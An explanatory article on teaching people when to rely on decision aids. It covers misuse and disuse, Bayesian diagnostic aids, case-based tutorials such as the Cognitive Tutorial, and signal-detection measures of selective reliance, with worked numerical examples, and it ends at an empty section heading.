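# Training users to calibrate trust in decision aids with worked examples and failure cases

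## Decision aids and the problem of knowing when to rely on them

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, prediction or probability, and the person makes the final decision. Some hospitals have software that estimates whether a discharged patient will return within 30 days, and a doctor decides what to do about the estimate. Some courts give judges a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. These tools make mistakes, so users need to know when the advice is reliable. One way to teach this is a tutorial that people take before they start using the tool. They study worked examples (solved cases, shown with the steps or reasons that lead to the answer) and failure cases (cases in which the tool's advice is wrong or misleading), and practise predicting whether the tool will get a new case right.

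The need is greatest when the aid is opaque, meaning that the user cannot follow how it gets from the facts of a case to its advice. A large neural network is opaque to nearly everyone, often including the engineers who built it. But opacity also depends on the user. A formula that a statistician could write on one line is opaque to a clerk who sees only the resulting number. The aid and the user may also work from different facts. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mention a doctor who knows whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine, while the software bases its prediction on an electronic record that lacks this information. Two patients who look quite different to the doctor may therefore be identical in the software's data.

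### Trust and reliance

The basic distinction between misuse and disuse comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, which they attributed mostly to false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When a navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

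Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The usual working definitions for decision aids are slightly simpler. Trust is a person's belief that the aid will perform well, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance is whether the person follows the aid's advice.

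People can perform better with a decision aid without reporting more trust in it. The experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gave people short descriptions of how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve the joint performance of person and system, but they had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted it.

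Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the aid is, both overall and for each kind of case. Lee and See divide this into three properties. They use "calibration" for the overall match between trust and capability. "Resolution" is how much trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, users trust a very good aid and a mediocre one almost equally. "Specificity" is whether users trust particular functions in particular situations or the machine as a whole.

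Poor resolution also has a counterpart in behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures among them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone indifferent to risk who expected the same success rates would have bid 45, 35 and 25. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but only by 6 cents, when the success rates alone would justify a fall of 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some of the caution in their bids may have been about their own skill.

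Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports both with the same sort of aid. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 briefly shown photographs, and a "contrast detector" gave its own verdict on each. Students who saw the verdict before answering had an error rate of 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. If the pictures were equally hard in both cases, the gap reflects the detector's influence. In related experiments, students answered first, saw the verdict afterwards, and then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count towards a reward. Among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own.

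Training is meant to produce selective reliance, which means following the aid more often when it is right than when it is wrong. This is different from relying on it more or less overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) illustrates the difference with a highly accurate system. People who accept everything it recommends will do well, but they are merely complying and will accept its errors too.

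To rely on a decision aid selectively, a person needs some idea of when it fails. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) describes mental models as knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. A user's mental model of a decision aid is their working idea of how it behaves, which need not include how it works internally. Bansal and colleagues focus on one part of this model, the user's idea of the aid's "error boundary", which separates the cases the aid gets right from those it gets wrong.

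### Why average accuracy is not enough

A figure such as "80% accurate" is an average over many cases. The user has to decide about one case, and the aid may be much better or much worse than 80% on cases of that kind.

Suppose that 70% of all cases are of a common kind, on which the aid is right 95% of the time, and 30% are of a rare kind, on which it is right 45% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.80. The user, working alone, is right on 70% of both kinds. Out of 1,000 cases, different ways of using the aid give these numbers of correct decisions:

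| What the user does | Common cases (700) | Rare cases (300) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Always follows the aid | 665 | 135 | 800 |
| Follows it on a random 80% of cases | 630 | 150 | 780 |
| Follows it on common cases only | 665 | 210 | 875 |
| Follows it on rare cases only | 490 | 135 | 625 |

A user who knows only the average accuracies, 80% for the aid and 70% for themselves, should always follow the aid. Following it only 80% of the time, to match its accuracy, gives worse results. To do better, the user needs to know where the errors are. Following the aid only on common cases raises accuracy to 87.5%, even though neither the aid nor the user has become better at the task.

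The table also shows why the amount of reliance is a poor guide to how well a user relies on the aid. The "random 80%" user follows 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. The "common cases only" user follows the aid in only 70% of cases, but follows 665 of the 800 right recommendations (83%) and only 35 of the 200 wrong ones (17.5%). This reliance is strongly selective but not perfect, because the user still follows the aid's 35 errors on common cases and gives up its 135 right answers on rare ones.

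The analysis so far treats every error as equally bad. Bansal and colleagues ran a game in which accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing, so accepting pays only if the aid is right more than 80% of the time. Someone who always accepted the advice of the aid in the table would on average earn nothing, while someone who accepted it only on common cases would earn 2.1 cents per case.

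People's mistakes in using an aid can cluster in the same way. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to accept correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of their opportunities to accept correct advice.

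### What confidence scores and explanations leave out

An obvious remedy is to show users how likely each recommendation is to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction, saw information from a machine-learning model and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them saw a confidence score, in the form "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. Workers who saw the score relied on the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at every confidence level. However, the score did not make final decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the workers, so when they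 doubted the model, they had no better answer of their own.

Confidence scores can also be wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI whose scores were too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence meant low accuracy. Participants learned from repeated experience to correct for each distortion. This is encouraging for training because it shows that people can learn from cases how much to trust what a tool displays.

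The other common remedy is to explain each output, for instance with a chart of how much each attribute pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues tried such charts and found no effect on selective reliance or accuracy, but only nine people saw them, so the result rules out very little. Later work has mostly found the same. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept correct recommendations but no better at rejecting incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 once they saw explanations, but their accuracy was no higher than with the prediction alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect of explanations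 even on confidence, or on how much people said they relied on the system.

One reason may be that an explanation of this kind tells users why the aid gave this answer, when they need to know how often answers like it are wrong. A plausible list of reasons can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish local explanations, which justify one decision, from global ones, which describe how the system works. They argue that any AI system has regions of competence and incompetence, and that users can learn the borders between them by watching it succeed and fail.

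Training can teach users beforehand which kinds of case the aid handles badly. They can apply this knowledge to every case, even when the screen shows no score or a poor one. It may even let them prevent a failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study using a combat game in which the researchers had secretly made the AI players fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked out the rule could move their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner, and then use the AI safely.

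A lack of such knowledge is only one reason people make bad decisions about an aid. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists three causes: people may not notice that they can choose between the machine and working by hand, they may misjudge how well each would do, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. Lessons about where an aid fails address the misjudgement, but they would do less for the students who knew the detector was better and chose their own answers anyway.

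### Two conditions for training to help

This kind of training can improve decisions only if the aid's errors follow a pattern that users can recognise in new cases.

If the aid in the table were right on 80% of both common and rare cases, its average accuracy would be unchanged, but there would be nothing to teach about the two kinds of case, and the best policy would be to always follow it. Real aids fall somewhere between this example and the one in the table. Bansal and colleagues measured how the pattern of errors affects learning with a game in which workers decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on coloured shapes and got feedback after every round. The shapes were arbitrary, so workers could learn only when the AI erred. They scored higher when one simple rule covered the errors (say, red squares) than when it took two (red squares or small circles). Scores also generally fell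 as the number of visible features grew.

Noise in the AI's errors hindered learning more. Workers still improved with practice when the AI erred on only 70% or 85% of the shapes that fitted the rule and never on the others. But when it erred on 85% of the shapes that fitted and 15% of those that did not, the share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to half. Following the rule would still have helped, but few workers found it by trial and error. The groups were small, with 25 workers per condition before the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. A lesson might help more than experience in such cases, because a teacher who already knows the rule can state it.

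Recognising the pattern is a separate difficulty. A rule such as "the aid is weak on rare cases" is useless to someone who cannot tell a rare case when it arrives, and partial recognition is worth less than one might expect. Let *r* be the share of rare cases that the user correctly spots, and *m* the share of common cases that the user mistakes for rare ones. If the user follows the aid except on cases that seem rare, overall accuracy in the example is

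accuracy = 0.80 + 0.075*r* − 0.175*m*

With perfect recognition (*r* = 1, *m* = 0), this gives the 87.5% in the table. A user who spots 60% of the rare cases but also misclassifies 20% of the common ones gets 81%, which removes most of the gain. If *r* is less than about 2.3 times *m*, the user would have been more accurate without learning the rule. Misclassifying common cases reduces accuracy so much because they are numerous and the aid is very good at them.

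Users also cannot reliably judge which cases are risky by how difficult they find them. Anthis and colleagues describe the abilities of current AI systems as a "jagged frontier", meaning that the systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard.

The example also assumes that the user does better than the aid on the rare cases where the aid is weak, getting 70% right against the aid's 45%. If the user had also been right on only 45% of these cases, overriding the aid would have gained nothing, however well they recognised them. Zhang and colleagues encountered roughly this problem with their income predictions. The 2023 paper on behaviour descriptions likewise concludes that the benefit depends on how obvious the AI's failures already are to people, and on whether people can correct the output once they know it is wrong.

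## From Bayesian decision aids to tutorials built on cases

Case-based tutorials for decision aids began with Bayesian aids, which calculate the probability of each possible answer from the evidence in a case. Users of the first such aids, in the 1960s, mainly had to supply good information. The question of how they should judge the advice came later.

### How a Bayesian aid combines a prior with evidence

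A Bayesian aid starts from a prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone looks at the evidence in the case. It then adjusts this probability for each piece of evidence. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence occurs when the hypothesis is true, divided by how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. The rule is easiest to write in odds:

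posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Posterior" just means "after the evidence". When there are several pieces of evidence, the aid multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each.

In this example with invented numbers, 25% of the patients who arrive at a hospital with sudden abdominal pain have appendicitis, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. Pain on the lower right side occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A certain kind of tenderness occurs in 60% and 30% of these groups, which gives a ratio of 2. For a patient with both signs, the odds are 1/3 × 3.5 × 2 = 2.33, or a probability of 70%. For a patient who has the pain but not the tenderness, the ratio for tenderness becomes 0.40/0.70 = 0.57, and the probability is 40%.

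The formula also shows how the aid can mislead. If a second hospital sees many more patients with minor complaints, so that only 10% have appendicitis, a patient there with both signs has a 44% probability of appendicitis. An aid that still uses the first hospital's prior will display 70%. The multiplication is also valid only if the two signs occur independently, both among patients with appendicitis and among those without it. If the signs tend to occur together, the aid counts some of the evidence twice.

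Two further problems come from what people put into the aid. If a doctor records tenderness that is not there, the answer rises from 40% to 70%. An aid that chooses between several diseases divides 100% among those on its list, even if the patient has a disease that the designers left out. One of the listed diseases may then get a high probability.

Someone who knows the formula and its assumptions can construct a case in which the aid's advice will be wrong, so lesson writers don't need to observe the aid failing first.

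### Ward Edwards and the division of labour

The American psychologist Ward Edwards wanted to use Bayesian calculation because people are bad at doing it in their heads. In a typical experiment of the 1960s, one bag contains 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. People usually say the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is between 70% and 80%.

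The right answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so after cancelling, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. Edwards called the tendency to revise opinions too little "conservatism".

His remedy was the probabilistic information processing system, or PIP. People would consider each report separately and estimate how much more likely it was under one hypothesis than under another, and a computer would combine the estimates with Bayes' rule. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, used a simulated military crisis to compare a PIP with three other arrangements in which operators had to combine the information in their heads. Evidence that led the PIP to odds of 99 to 1 led the next best arrangement to odds of only 4.5 to 1.

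More extreme odds are an improvement only if the individual estimates are sound, and a computer that multiplies bad estimates will assign high odds to a wrong answer. But the result shows that it matters a lot whether a person or a computer combines the estimates.

Another experiment in the same work matters more for the history of training. PIP operators performed worse when they knew the system's current conclusion. One solution is to hide it from the people who supply the estimates, which works if someone else makes the decision. But this doesn't help a doctor or pilot who has to see the aid's conclusion and decide whether to act on it.

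### The Leeds system for abdominal pain

Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a Bayesian aid for that kind of user. A doctor examined a patient with acute abdominal pain and recorded the symptoms and signs on a standard form. The computer then calculated the probability of each disease on a short list, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer. The doctor remained responsible for the diagnosis.

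De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested the system on 304 patients. It made the correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

The Leeds group also tested Edwards's idea that experts could supply the probabilities. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain Using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, ran two versions of the program on 472 patients. One used frequencies from the records of 600 earlier patients and did better than unaided doctors. The other used doctors' own estimates of those frequencies and often did worse than unaided doctors, especially on the less common diseases. So although the doctors diagnosed patients reasonably well, their knowledge of how often each sign goes with each disease was weak.

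The doctors also improved during the Leeds trial. In a 1974 follow-up, de Dombal and colleagues reported that the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and that surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial ended, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels. More of the improvement would probably have lasted if the doctors had simply learned to diagnose better. It seems to have depended on the trial's routine, in which they filled in forms, saw the computer's answer and found out whether they had been right.

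A much larger trial raised the same issue. *Computer Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres, and compared a baseline period with a later period in which the doctors had the system. The accuracy of the doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of burst appendixes among patients with appendicitis fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Doctors used the system in about three quarters of the cases where they could have.

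The system introduced structured forms and regular feedback on results along with the computer's calculation, and later commentators credited much of the gain to the forms and feedback. A form reminds a junior doctor to ask every relevant question, which can improve the diagnosis even if the doctor never looks at the computer's answer. Feedback shows the doctor which diagnoses were wrong. The overall before-and-after figures don't show how much of the 20-point rise came from each of the three.

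This suggests that orderly practice with feedback can help a lot. However, a group that practises on cases may improve because its members have become better at diagnosis, without learning when to believe the computer. To separate these effects, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same practice and feedback on the task but no lesson about the aid.

### Teaching users how the aid reasons

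Expert systems drew more attention to what users should understand in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs reached conclusions by applying rules that people had written. One of the best known, MYCIN, gave advice on bacterial infections and could display an English version of its rules. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the computer scientist William Clancey argued in 1981 that users of expert systems need a mental model of the rules as a whole. Clancey wanted these systems to keep facts about the subject, such as what causes what, separate from the strategy for reasoning about them, so that people could follow both.

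The same review describes an early experiment with an aid that used probability calculations. Berry and Broadbent (1987) asked participants to identify which factory was polluting a river by choosing which pollutants to test for. The software recommended tests, and the experimenters explained its recommendations. Participants who received an explanation and then had to explain things aloud did significantly better than those who had to talk aloud without having received one. They kept their advantage in later trials without the aid, as did participants who had been able to ask why the software made a particular recommendation.

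This result supports the idea that learners should do more with an explanation than read it. It is weaker evidence about reliance, because the experiment measured how well people solved the pollution problem, not whether they became better at noticing bad recommendations.

Lehner and Zirk (1987), in *Cognitive Factors in User/Expert-System Interaction*, tested whether people work better with an expert system when they understand how it solves problems. An accurate mental model of the system improved joint performance, even when the person and the system used different procedures.

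One explanation for the finding about different procedures is that a system using the same method as the user will tend to make the same mistakes, and then neither can correct the other. A system with a different method may be right where the user is wrong, but its advice will also look odd more often. Users who don't know where the advice comes from have no good way to tell whether odd advice is right, and a mental model of the system presumably helps them do so.

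Still, knowing how a system reasons helps users only indirectly to judge when to rely on it. Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues (1997, 1998), in two papers titled *Trust in Decision Aids*, proposed to train that judgement directly. They treated trust as the conclusion of an argument about the present situation. A user has reasons to expect good advice from the aid, and also knows of conditions under which those reasons would not hold. Training should teach users to recognise these conditions. They developed the proposal around an aid for helicopter pilots. To take an invented example, a pilot might learn to trust the aid's routes when its information about enemy positions is recent, and to trust them less when the last report is an hour old.

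In this approach, the user does not have to choose at once between following the advice and rejecting it. There is also the option of taking time to check. A small calculation shows why knowledge of the situation is valuable here. Suppose that following wrong advice costs 10 points and rejecting right advice costs 5, while a check costs 1 point and always reveals the truth. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, the average costs are:

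- following the advice: 10(1 − *p*)
- rejecting it: 5*p*
- checking it: 1

Checking loses the fewest points on average when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.9. A user who knows only that the aid is 80% accurate should therefore check every case, losing 1 point each time. In the earlier example, the aid is 95% accurate on common cases (70% of the total) and 45% accurate on rare ones. A user who can tell the two apart should follow the aid on common cases, losing 0.5 points on average, and check only the rare ones. The average loss then falls to 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.65 points per case.

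Time pressure can make checking less worthwhile. If the penalty for a check is 3 points instead of 1, the user should check only when *p* is between 0.6 and 0.7. On the rare cases, the user should then reject the aid's advice without checking, for an expected loss of 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 points. A pilot in combat and an analyst with no deadline could therefore trust an aid equally and be right to treat its advice differently.

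Cohen and colleagues' proposal contains most of what the later tutorials try to teach, but instructors must still work out how to present these conditions in a form that users will remember and recognise.

### The Experiential User Guide

Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work, addressed this by having users encounter the conditions in cases. *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools* (Mueller and Klein, 2011) set out this form of training, which grew out of work on Bayesian decision aids and became known as the Experiential User Guide.

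Mueller and Klein summarise the method briefly in later publications with other colleagues. The 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues describes it as a way to create instructional materials that explain AI systems to users. In the 2021 *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller and colleagues say that their view that users learn a tool's limits by watching it succeed and fail comes from this method. They add that the method combines global and local explanation, because it aims to give users a picture of the whole tool through individual cases, each with a local explanation of what happened.

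Neither summary names the specific tool or reports a test of the guide. The 2011 article is therefore useful here as the source of a method, but evidence on whether it works has to come from later experiments.

The appendicitis aid shows what such a guide could add to a written warning. A manual might correctly state that the prior comes from one hospital's records, but many doctors would read this and do nothing with it. In a case-based lesson, the doctor would enter a patient with both signs and get an answer of 70%. The doctor would then see the same patient at the second hospital, where the answer should be 44%, and find that the aid still displays 70%. The lesson contains the same fact as the manual, but it also shows how large the error is and what it looks like on the screen.

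Ordinary manuals also work badly when a decision aid gives wrong advice. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, a dissertation that Mueller supervised, describes the typical help manual as a "just-in-time" tool. People search it for a keyword when they have a problem, and hope that the text or picture they find will solve it. This works for a question such as how to print a report, but a user who believes wrong advice does not know there is a problem to look up.

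Linja argues that training in rules and their application leads to deeper processing and to skills that transfer better to new situations. This is a reasonable prediction from research on learning, although manuals can contain cases too, and a poorly designed tutorial can be just as forgettable. A tutorial's more basic advantage may be that people take it before the aid gives them its first bad recommendation.

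### From the guide to the Cognitive Tutorial

The Experiential User Guide was used a second time in the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the website of XAITK, a software toolkit. The programme aimed to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems.

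DARPA put most of the effort into software, selecting eleven teams to develop AI systems that could explain themselves and one team to work on the psychology of explanation. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had listed a psychological model of explanation as a separate technical area in the programme plan. The psychology team included Mueller, Klein and Clancey, so people who had worked on tutoring and expert systems in earlier decades were now dealing with neural networks.

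The programme's managers wanted users to be able to answer practical questions about an AI system. Gunning's (2017) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" among the questions a user might want to ask. An explanation of a single output does not answer any of these.

In the 2021 paper, Mueller and colleagues complain that developers in their field often start with an assumption about what makes an explanation good, build an algorithm around it, and never test whether it helps users achieve anything. A tutorial is an alternative to such an algorithm. People can write one without changing the AI system, and users can study it before seeing the system's first real recommendation.

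In this setting the Experiential User Guide became the Cognitive Tutorial. Linja defines Cognitive Tutorials as global explanations that train people in "cognitively challenging systems" to give them a more accurate mental model and help them better predict the system's output. A tutorial's author considers what data the system needs, how it represents and processes them, and what form its output takes, then chooses among lesson formats such as walkthroughs and troubleshooting exercises.

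ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from a training company where Klein leads the work on AI, places the Cognitive Tutorial between an instruction manual and a training module. Such a tutorial should identify where a user's mental model does not match what the system does. It should also condense the lessons that people otherwise learn over a long period of use, including common errors and experts' workarounds.

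ShadowBox cites machine translation as one system for which people have used the tutorial. Many users know how to paste in a text and get a translation, but have little idea how or why the software makes mistakes. This is a good example because users who cannot read the original language have no direct way to spot a mistranslation, and fluent output looks right to them. Knowing which kinds of sentence tend to go wrong may be their only warning. However, ShadowBox sells this kind of service, and the page gives no measurements of how much users improved.

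### What changes when the aid learns from data

Like machine learning systems, Bayesian decision aids could draw on data rather than being written entirely by hand. The Leeds system took its probabilities from the records of 600 patients, which made it work better. But people had chosen the diseases, the signs to record and the rule for combining them. Anyone who wanted to know why the program favoured appendicitis could look up how often each sign occurred with each disease and repeat the multiplication.

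Training a large neural network sets millions or billions of numbers that have no such labels. Developers choose the data, the general design and the training procedure, but they do not specify which features of a case should count as evidence, or how strongly. A person can read every number and still not know what the network will do with the next case.

An explanation of how a Bayesian aid works, such as the one for appendicitis, also largely explains when it fails, because the failures follow from the prior, the independence assumption and the list of diseases. With a neural network, a user could take a good course on how such networks learn and still not know whether this particular one has trouble with elderly patients or with images taken in poor light. Mueller's *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes recent AI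 systems as highly capable but prone to unexpected failures that are hard to understand.

Decision aids can also fail in ways that people do not, so a lesson author cannot choose failure cases by what people find difficult. In an extreme example, researchers made a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that caused an image classifier to label it a rifle. This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary errors are usually less strange.

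Someone writing a Cognitive Tutorial therefore has to find the failures by observation. For a lesson on Tesla's driver-assistance software, for example, Linja collected problems that drivers had reported on social media. Such reports come from real use and can be collected without access to the inside of the system. But the sample is skewed, because drivers are more likely to post about a frightening or funny mistake than a dull one, and they rarely post about the hundreds of times the software handled the same kind of junction correctly. The reports can show that a type of failure exists, but not how often it happens.

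The tutorial's author will usually find tendencies in the system's behaviour. Linja accepts that no set of rules may predict a learned system perfectly, and proposes giving learners rules with probabilities attached. Explicit Rule Learning, a type of Cognitive Tutorial, combines such rules with examples and practice. A Bayesian aid also uses probabilities, but gets them by a known calculation. The designers of the appendicitis aid can therefore say exactly what it will display for any patient, whereas the driving lesson's author can say only what the car has tended to do in situations that looked similar.

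A tutorial built on cases can also teach patterns that do not exist. Suppose an aid is wrong on 20% of cases of every kind. An author who does not know this sorts the cases into 20 categories and tries ten from each. Each category has about a 12% chance of showing four or more errors by luck alone. The author should expect two or three categories to look at least twice as bad as average, and could easily think of a plausible reason for each. A learner who then rejects the aid's advice in those categories gives up advice that is right 80% of the time. Authors can guard against this by testing each suspected pattern on new cases before teaching it. If the aid used a known formula, the author could derive its weaknesses from the formula instead.

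## Measuring whether users rely on the right advice

Researchers who test a tutorial usually measure one or more of four things: how much users say they trust the aid, how well they can predict what it will do, how often they follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong, and how accurate their final decisions are. A tutorial can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

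### Trust ratings and predictions

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about the aid. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated from 1 to 7. Such ratings are quick to collect but predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

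A single rating also can't show whether trust differs between kinds of case. Someone who knows exactly where the aid fails and someone who vaguely doubts all of its advice may both answer 4. Researchers would learn more by asking how many of ten cases of a particular kind the aid will get right, because they can compare the answer with the aid's record.

Prediction tests measure the user's mental model more directly. Participants look at a case and predict either what the aid will answer or whether its answer will be right, which are different skills. Suppose an aid labels every animal standing in snow a wolf. A user who has noticed this can predict its output perfectly but may not know which of the animals are dogs. If the aid is right on 80 of 100 cases, a person who has learned nothing can score 80% on predicting correctness by always answering "right", so scores should be compared with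 that baseline. People who foresee an error may still follow the advice, so a good score on either test is only indirect evidence about reliance.

### Separating willingness from discrimination

Researchers can measure this more directly by counting how often users follow the aid when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. They need both rates because a course may change people's general willingness to follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

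Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of 100 cases. An untrained user follows 90% of its right advice and 90% of its wrong advice. Two courses try to improve on this:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | 0 | 74 |
| After Course A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 56 |
| After Course B | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 84 |

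Both courses reduce the share of wrong advice that users follow, but Course A does so only by making users more sceptical of all advice. Its users reject six more wrong recommendations than before, but also 24 more right ones. A researcher who measured only overreliance would miss the increase in rejected right advice and call both courses a success.

The sensitivity column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on noisy evidence. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the user some impression of how good it is. These impressions vary from case to case in a bell curve, and there is one curve for right advice and another for wrong advice. The user follows any recommendation whose impression is above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

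*d′* = z(rate for right advice) − z(rate for wrong advice)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, the usual unit of spread for a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −0.25 for 40%. Sensitivity after Course B is therefore 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. Before training and after Course A, the two rates are equal, so sensitivity is 0.

A second number describes the threshold:

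*c* = −½ [z(rate for right advice) + z(rate for wrong advice)]

A negative *c* means the user leans towards following advice. Users' *c* was −1.28 before training, −0.25 after Course A and −0.51 after Course B. So both courses made users more cautious, but only Course B improved their discrimination.

Subtracting one rate from the other would also expose Course A, but the result depends on the threshold. A user who follows 77% of right advice and 23% of wrong advice has a gap of 54 points, and one who follows 98% and 69% has a gap of 29, yet both have a sensitivity of about 1.5. This comparison holds only if the bell curves are a fair description, and one pair of rates per user is not enough to check that, so it is best to publish the two raw rates as well.

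*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied signal detection theory to spotting an AI system's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used it on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of fake videos. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to correct advice in 34% of cases and to incorrect advice in 20%. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any advice.

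### Why higher accuracy may not mean better judgement

The accuracy of the final decisions is what an employer or a patient cares about, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured it. Unfortunately, accuracy can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with discrimination. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show this for yes-or-no decisions. If the aid's accuracy is *p* and a user with no discrimination follows a share *A* of its advice, the user's expected accuracy is

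(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*

When *p* is 80%, following ten more recommendations out of 100 adds six correct decisions on average, even if the user picks them at random. A course that merely advertised the aid would therefore raise accuracy.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions that counted as appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that they changed how people responded to right advice differently from wrong advice, so people apparently just followed the aid somewhat more. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, in which accuracy and agreement rates look the same for two designs although one of them has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

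Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, *Q*, for the quality of reliance. For a given number of recommendations followed, it places the user's accuracy on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). An untrained user in the example follows 90 recommendations, so between 70 and 90 decisions must be correct. The user gets 74 right, which gives a *Q* of 0.2. After Course A, the user follows 60, the possible range is 40 to 80, and 56 correct decisions give a *Q* of 0.4. *Q* has doubled although the user still can't tell right advice from wrong. After Course B, *Q* is 0.6. The score usefully shows what was attainable, but sensitivity is the better measure of whether a tutorial taught users to distinguish right advice from wrong.

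### How much discrimination a user needs

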